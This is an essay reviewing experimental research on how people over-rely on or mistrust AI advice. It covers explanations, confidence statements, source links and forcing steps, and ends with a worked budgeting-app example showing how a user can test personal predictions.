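Help in judging advice should lead people to follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often. Lowering their trust in all advice does not achieve this. Suppose an AI answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and its users follow 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. A prominent warning lowers both figures by 20 percentage points. The users now reject four more wrong answers (20% of 20) but also 16 more right ones (20% of 80). They overrely on the AI less, but they also get fewer questions right unless they can answer most of those they rejected the AI's advice on themselves.

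*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into two groups. Some help people understand a system and how reliable it is, for example through explanations or statements of confidence. Others get people to weigh the evidence for themselves, for example by making them decide before they see the system's advice.

### Explanations with nothing in them

People sometimes respond to being given an explanation, regardless of its content. The psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let someone else go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed to a request with no reason, and 94% agreed if the person asking claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

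*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same effect with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Another ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The last ten read how the app used her details to calculate calories and nutrients, and how certain each recommendation was.

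When people rated from 1 to 5 whether they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, the median was 3 with no explanation, 4 with an empty one and 5 with a real one. People who saw the empty explanations agreed that these had made the algorithm easier to understand. Four people in each group with explanations chose the salad, and nobody in the group without them did. With so few people, this could be luck. If the empty explanations had no effect, four salad-choosers among 20 people would all end up in the same group about 9% of the time.

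Empty explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Fewer of them followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image-recognition system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Explanations may improve a system's reputation if nobody examines them, but harm it if they look silly.

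Tests of what people have learned are more revealing than ratings. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people who practised on chess puzzles did significantly better in later tests if they were given explanations they could act on rather than empty ones.

### Showing how a system works

Real information about a system can also make it seem more or less accurate, depending on what the user expected. Springer and Whittaker (2018) showed this in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* with a mood meter that worked moderately well, differing from people's own mood ratings by about 16 points out of 100 on average. The meter Springer had tested a year earlier gave random readings.

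Forty-one people wrote about an emotional experience while the meter's gauge moved. Some saw only the gauge, while others also saw each word that affected the score highlighted in a colour from green to red. Afterwards, everyone rated the meter's accuracy, how positive their writing was, and how positive the meter's score was. The gap between the last two ratings measured how far the score had violated their expectations.

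Among people who saw only the meter, perceived accuracy fell strongly as the gap between the meter and the writer widened (a correlation of −0.90). Among those who also saw the highlighting, the correlation was −0.18 and not significant. Highlighting lowered perceived accuracy by roughly one and a half points out of seven when the meter agreed with the writer, and raised it by about as much when they were three points apart. These figures are approximate because two rows of the published statistical table seem to be mixed up.

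The highlighting let users who were happy with the overall reading see mistakes in it. One had written "I was not thrilled" and saw that the meter rated "thrilled" as very positive. Another, quoted in Springer and Whittaker's shorter account, *What Are You Hiding?* (2018), complained, "Family is bad for me but it was marked in green." The highlighting also let users who disagreed with the overall reading see why the meter had produced it. In an earlier set of interviews, one participant had found the meter inaccurate until the highlighting showed that it had counted "my best friend" as positive in a story about the friend's arrest.

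Highlighting made participants' ratings a worse guide to whether the meter had assessed their own text correctly. But one text is weak evidence of how accurate the meter is in general, so participants who moved away from extreme ratings may have judged that more accurately. The experiment can't settle this, because no participants estimated how often the meter would be right for other people.

In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) reports a similar pattern from an earlier field experiment with 103 people taking an online course. Other students graded their essays, and an algorithm adjusted the grades. The experiment measured trust on a scale from 0 to 6, combining ratings of understanding, fairness, accuracy and trust in the graders.

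| What students saw with their grade | Trust after a disappointing grade | Trust after a grade close to what they expected |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence giving the grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| An explanation of how the algorithm corrected for biased graders | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The same explanation plus the original and adjusted grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The explanation closed the gap between disappointed and satisfied students, but adding the grades themselves reopened it. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures confused students or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. Kizilcec didn't check which grades were right, so the explanation may have led some students to accept a fair grade and others to accept an unfair one.

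### Explanations that sell wrong answers

To test whether explanations improve judgement, researchers need to know when the advice is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020, final version 2021), Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that had most influenced the answer. About 100 people did each version of each task, and they earned money for correct answers.

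Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the tasks. In the beer task, people got 89% right when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations of the AI's preferred answer tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Participants in the review tasks found out after every review whether they had been right, but even this feedback did not make the explanations useful. Replacing the AI's explanations with ones written by a person did not help either.

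The researchers also tried showing arguments for two answers whenever the AI was less confident. People then followed its uncertain answers less, as intended, but their overall accuracy still didn't improve significantly.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) studied a more recent language model and found that links to sources help people judge its answers better than explanations do. In the study, 308 people answered questions such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each saw some right and some wrong answers from an AI, with or without an explanation and with or without three links. The last column shows how many questions people would get right if half of the AI's answers were right.

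| What came with the AI's answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong | People's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 52% |

When people saw only the answers, they agreed with wrong ones more than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong by themselves. Adding explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding only links helped people tell the two apart, increasing agreement with right answers and reducing it with wrong ones.

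Explanations can still improve people's scores if the AI is usually right. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same rates of agreement would give people a score of about 63% without explanations and 72% with them. But agreeing with every prediction would give them 90%. The explanations would raise scores by making people agree with the AI more often, but wouldn't help them spot the 10% of predictions that are wrong.

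Links also slowed people down when the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, from an average of 0.89 minutes per question to 1.39. People opened a link only about a quarter of the time, so part of the links' effect must have come from their mere presence. Twenty-nine people said they had rejected an answer because it had no links. The links in the experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages, but a system that attached irrelevant links to wrong answers could mislead people who trust an answer because it has links.

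People did notice some explanations that contradicted themselves. One accompanied a wrong answer of "yes" to the question about Brazil, but its figures, 213 million people in Brazil and 430 million on the continent, put only about half of the continent's population in Brazil. Participants were more often right when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did.

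*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations could make people less likely to doubt a wrong prediction, even when the explanations contained visible mistakes. In the 2022 experiment, 218 people rated six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. An algorithm supposedly scored each applicant's suitability, and three of its scores were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a chart of how the applicant's grades, experience and skills had affected the score. When the score was too low, the chart was wrong as well. In one chart, a final grade greatly lowered the applicant's score, although the CV showed that the grade was above average.

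People's own ratings differed from the accurate scores by 15 points on average and from the inaccurate ones by 27, so they noticed that something was wrong. But people who saw explanatory charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who did not. The charts had little effect when the scores were accurate. They also raised people's ratings of how well they understood the algorithm from 2.58 to 3.04 out of 5. Hunsicker and colleagues had expected the charts to expose the errors, but simply having an explanation may have reassured people.

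Studies that measure only trust can't show whether explanations help people judge accuracy, and their results conflict. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that explanations raised trust in all three formats it tested. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) found that full explanations lowered trust in a trustworthy system. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that explanations lowered trust in a highly accurate classifier and didn't change trust in a very inaccurate one.

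The effort of checking may account for much of the difference between links and explanations. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations keep people from accepting wrong advice only if they make the advice easier or more worthwhile to check. A link to population figures lets someone check an answer about Brazil in seconds. Someone checking a chart about a job applicant has to compare five of its bars with a CV and decide what each bar should have been.

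### Stated confidence and longer answers

A system could also tell people how likely each of its answers is to be right. Language models often have useful information about this that their users never see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared the probability that a model assigned to its own answer with people's estimates of the chance that the answer was right. The study tested GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and its two main experiments had 301 participants.

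Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, the models assigned a higher probability to the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who had read the models' usual explanations rated the right one more likely to be correct only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

In one experiment, longer answers made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (54% with long explanations and 57% with a single sentence). Participants read only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" for some questions, and a long explanation for others, with a median length of 64 to 115 words depending on the model. The models tested are out of date, but people may still mistake length for knowledge when they read a newer model's answers.

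Steyvers and colleagues found that the wording of a model's answer strongly affected people's confidence in it. People were least confident when the model wrote that it was "not sure", more confident when it wrote "somewhat sure", and most confident when it wrote "sure". Among answers whose wording happened to match the model's own probability, people were noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the model's accuracy.

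Yet their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer would have been right in 39%. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if a person can act on the doubt, such as by looking up the answer, asking someone else or leaving the question blank.

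Words are an imprecise way to state a probability. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists many phrases and how often people relied on an answer that began with each one.

| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
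| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All of these percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences could be due to chance. But few writers would expect a 40-point gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure". People also relied on "I would answer it's" as often as on "I'm fairly sure it's", even though the first phrase doesn't express any level of confidence.

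*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) also reviews experiments in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event was common or its consequences were severe. A reader may therefore interpret "likely" differently in a forecast of rain than in a forecast of illness. Models may also use these words differently from people, a mismatch that *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) examines.

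Numbers avoid this ambiguity but don't necessarily help people judge accuracy. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

| How the display showed uncertainty | People agreed with right answers | People agreed with wrong answers |
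|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 83% | 52% |
| One score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 82% | 52% |
| Shading on each word | 89% | 57% |

No uncertainty display significantly improved people's accuracy or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more overall. Scores for each step made people less confident in their own answers, but also less likely to follow links or search the web, apparently because the scores took the place of checking. One person in that group saw no need to check because the AI had summarised "all key information".

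*Engaging with AI* (2025), by contrast, found that showing an AI's confidence led people to follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while written explanations made no significant difference. The findings may conflict because the confidence scores differed in quality. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used typical scores, which are often high even for wrong answers. In the beer and book tasks, the researchers had adjusted the AI's confidence to match its accuracy. The AI correctly judged 24 of the 25 reviews on which it was most confident and 18 of the other 25, so users had good reason to check the second group more carefully. People also need evidence that the confidence scores themselves are accurate.

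### Making people think before they see the advice

Designers can also interrupt the habit of accepting advice at a glance by using what researchers call cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that doctors and pilots already use them, including checklists and a pause to consider another diagnosis.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways to delay an AI's suggestion in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements but misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

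| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right one when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps clearly reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. If the AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, these averages imply that people chose correctly in about 72% of the remaining cases when they saw the suggestion at once, and about 67% with a forcing step. The steps may have led people to reject some correct suggestions as well as some wrong ones. This would be worthwhile if following a wrong suggestion does far more harm than rejecting a correct one.

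People also rated the system as more complex with the forcing steps, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. A company that chose its design by customer ratings might remove the feature that prevented the most mistakes. The experiment found no significant differences between the three steps, so it doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

Deciding first has another advantage in principle, because it leaves a record of what the person thought before the advice could influence them. But people may use that record badly. Lu and Yin's participants judged a model by how often it agreed with them, so they relied most on one that made the same mistakes they did.

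### Feedback and training

Lu and Yin found in their second experiment that telling people how accurate a system is can correct that habit. But people can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which predictions are wrong.

People can learn where a system fails from feedback on each answer if its mistakes follow a simple pattern, as some of Marvin's did in the assembly-line game. The mistakes on beer and book reviews may not have followed a pattern that people could learn in 50 rounds. Feedback seemed to help Shaw and Nave's participants, but they also received a bonus, so feedback alone may not explain the improvement.

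General knowledge about AI does not clearly help people judge how accurate a prediction is. Naito and Shirado found that people who scored higher on knowledge and use of AI were more likely to give up a guaranteed dollar because of a prediction. The teachers who felt most confident with technology were among the least likely to challenge an AI's harsh grades. Neither result shows what effect a course on AI would have, because people who know more about AI also differ in other ways, such as how much they like it.

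*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes, but does not test, teaching that corrects specific misunderstandings. Few people know what a score of 85% on a technical benchmark means for their own questions, so developers could publish plain summaries of where a model does well and badly. These might correct the false generalisations that Vafa and colleagues measured, such as assuming that a model good at economics can also do sums.

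Teaching people about a system's weaknesses can also make them too skeptical of it. In the experiment with cooking videos, students who saw the tool's weaknesses before its strengths underestimated those strengths. A fair test of a literacy course would therefore include many cases where the system's advice is correct, and measure how often people wrongly reject it.

Knowing that AI makes mistakes does not enable people to find them. In Villavicencio and colleagues' study, many of the people who answered medical questions said they checked the answers because they had seen AI get things wrong before. One described verifying everything carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right.

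### Five questions about a personal prediction

People who receive a prediction about themselves usually have no experimenter to tell them whether it is right. Suppose a budgeting app shows Nadia this message on the first of the month: "You are likely to go over budget, probably because of something you didn't plan." Two weeks later her boiler breaks, she goes over budget, and the app seems perceptive. She could ask five questions before believing the app.

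**How many other people, or other months, would it fit?** Nadia's bank statements show that she went over budget in eight of the last 12 months, so an app that made this prediction every month would have been right two thirds of the time. Her friends also have unplanned expenses in most months. There is some indirect experimental support for asking this question. Greene's students recognised that a sketch was not specific to them when he asked directly, which people often fail to consider unprompted. Kahneman and Tversky's participants knew the base rates but neglected them after reading a description, so it makes sense to write the base rate down before reading the prediction. This advice is based on reasoning rather than a trial.

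**What would count as a miss?** On the first of the month, Nadia decides that the prediction fails if she stays within her budget, or if she exceeds it without any single unplanned expense over £50. Without this rule, she could count a slightly expensive week of groceries as "something you didn't plan". This step is also based on reasoning rather than a direct test. Users of the random mood meter explained away its failures afterwards, but the researchers didn't test whether defining a failure in advance would have stopped them.

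**Does anyone record the misses?** For a year, Nadia writes down every forecast the app makes, including in months when it predicts no trouble. For simplicity, the only outcome she tracks is whether she went over budget.

| | Went over budget | Stayed within it |
|---|---|---|
| App predicted overspending | 5 | 1 |
| App predicted no trouble | 3 | 3 |

Five of the app's six warnings were correct, but she went over budget in eight of the 12 months. The app gave a warning in five of those eight months (63%) and in one of the other four (25%), a likelihood ratio of 2.5. If it had picked six months at random, it would still have had at least five correct warnings about 27% of the time, so the year's record is encouraging but weak evidence that the warnings are informative. In experiments, people adjust how much they rely on a system when they learn how accurate it is, but researchers gave them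 the accuracy figures, so they did not have to keep the records themselves.

A matching test checks whether people can pick out their own profile from several. Suppose Nadia and three friends use the same app. They print its descriptions of their spending habits, someone removes the names, shops and amounts, and each friend tries to find their own among the four. If they all guess, there is about a 26% chance that at least two will be right, but only a 1 in 256 chance that all four will be. Researchers have used matching tests to separate informative profiles from uninformative ones, but no one has tested whether taking one makes people better at judging the next prediction. Success would also not show that the app can forecast anyone's spending.

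To judge how accurate a prediction was, it helps to consider whether seeing it could have changed the outcome. A warning about overspending might make Nadia more careful, so that a good forecast turns out wrong. It might also make her feel that the month is already lost and buy a coat, which would help the forecast come true. Experiments with false sleep scores and false heartbeat feedback show that feedback can change how people feel and sometimes how they perform. People may also try to influence the system. Seventeen of Springer and Whittaker's 41 participants said they had changed their writing to affect the mood meter.

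Hiding some forecasts is a standard way to separate their accuracy from their influence, though none of these studies tested it as a habit for ordinary users. Nadia could have a friend receive the forecasts and toss a coin each month to decide whether to pass them on. The hidden forecasts would show how well the app predicts her spending. If she overspends less in months when she sees a warning than in months when her friend withholds one, the app may be worth using even if its forecasts are poor. She would need several years of monthly forecasts to be reasonably sure, so she might prefer an app that makes weekly ones.
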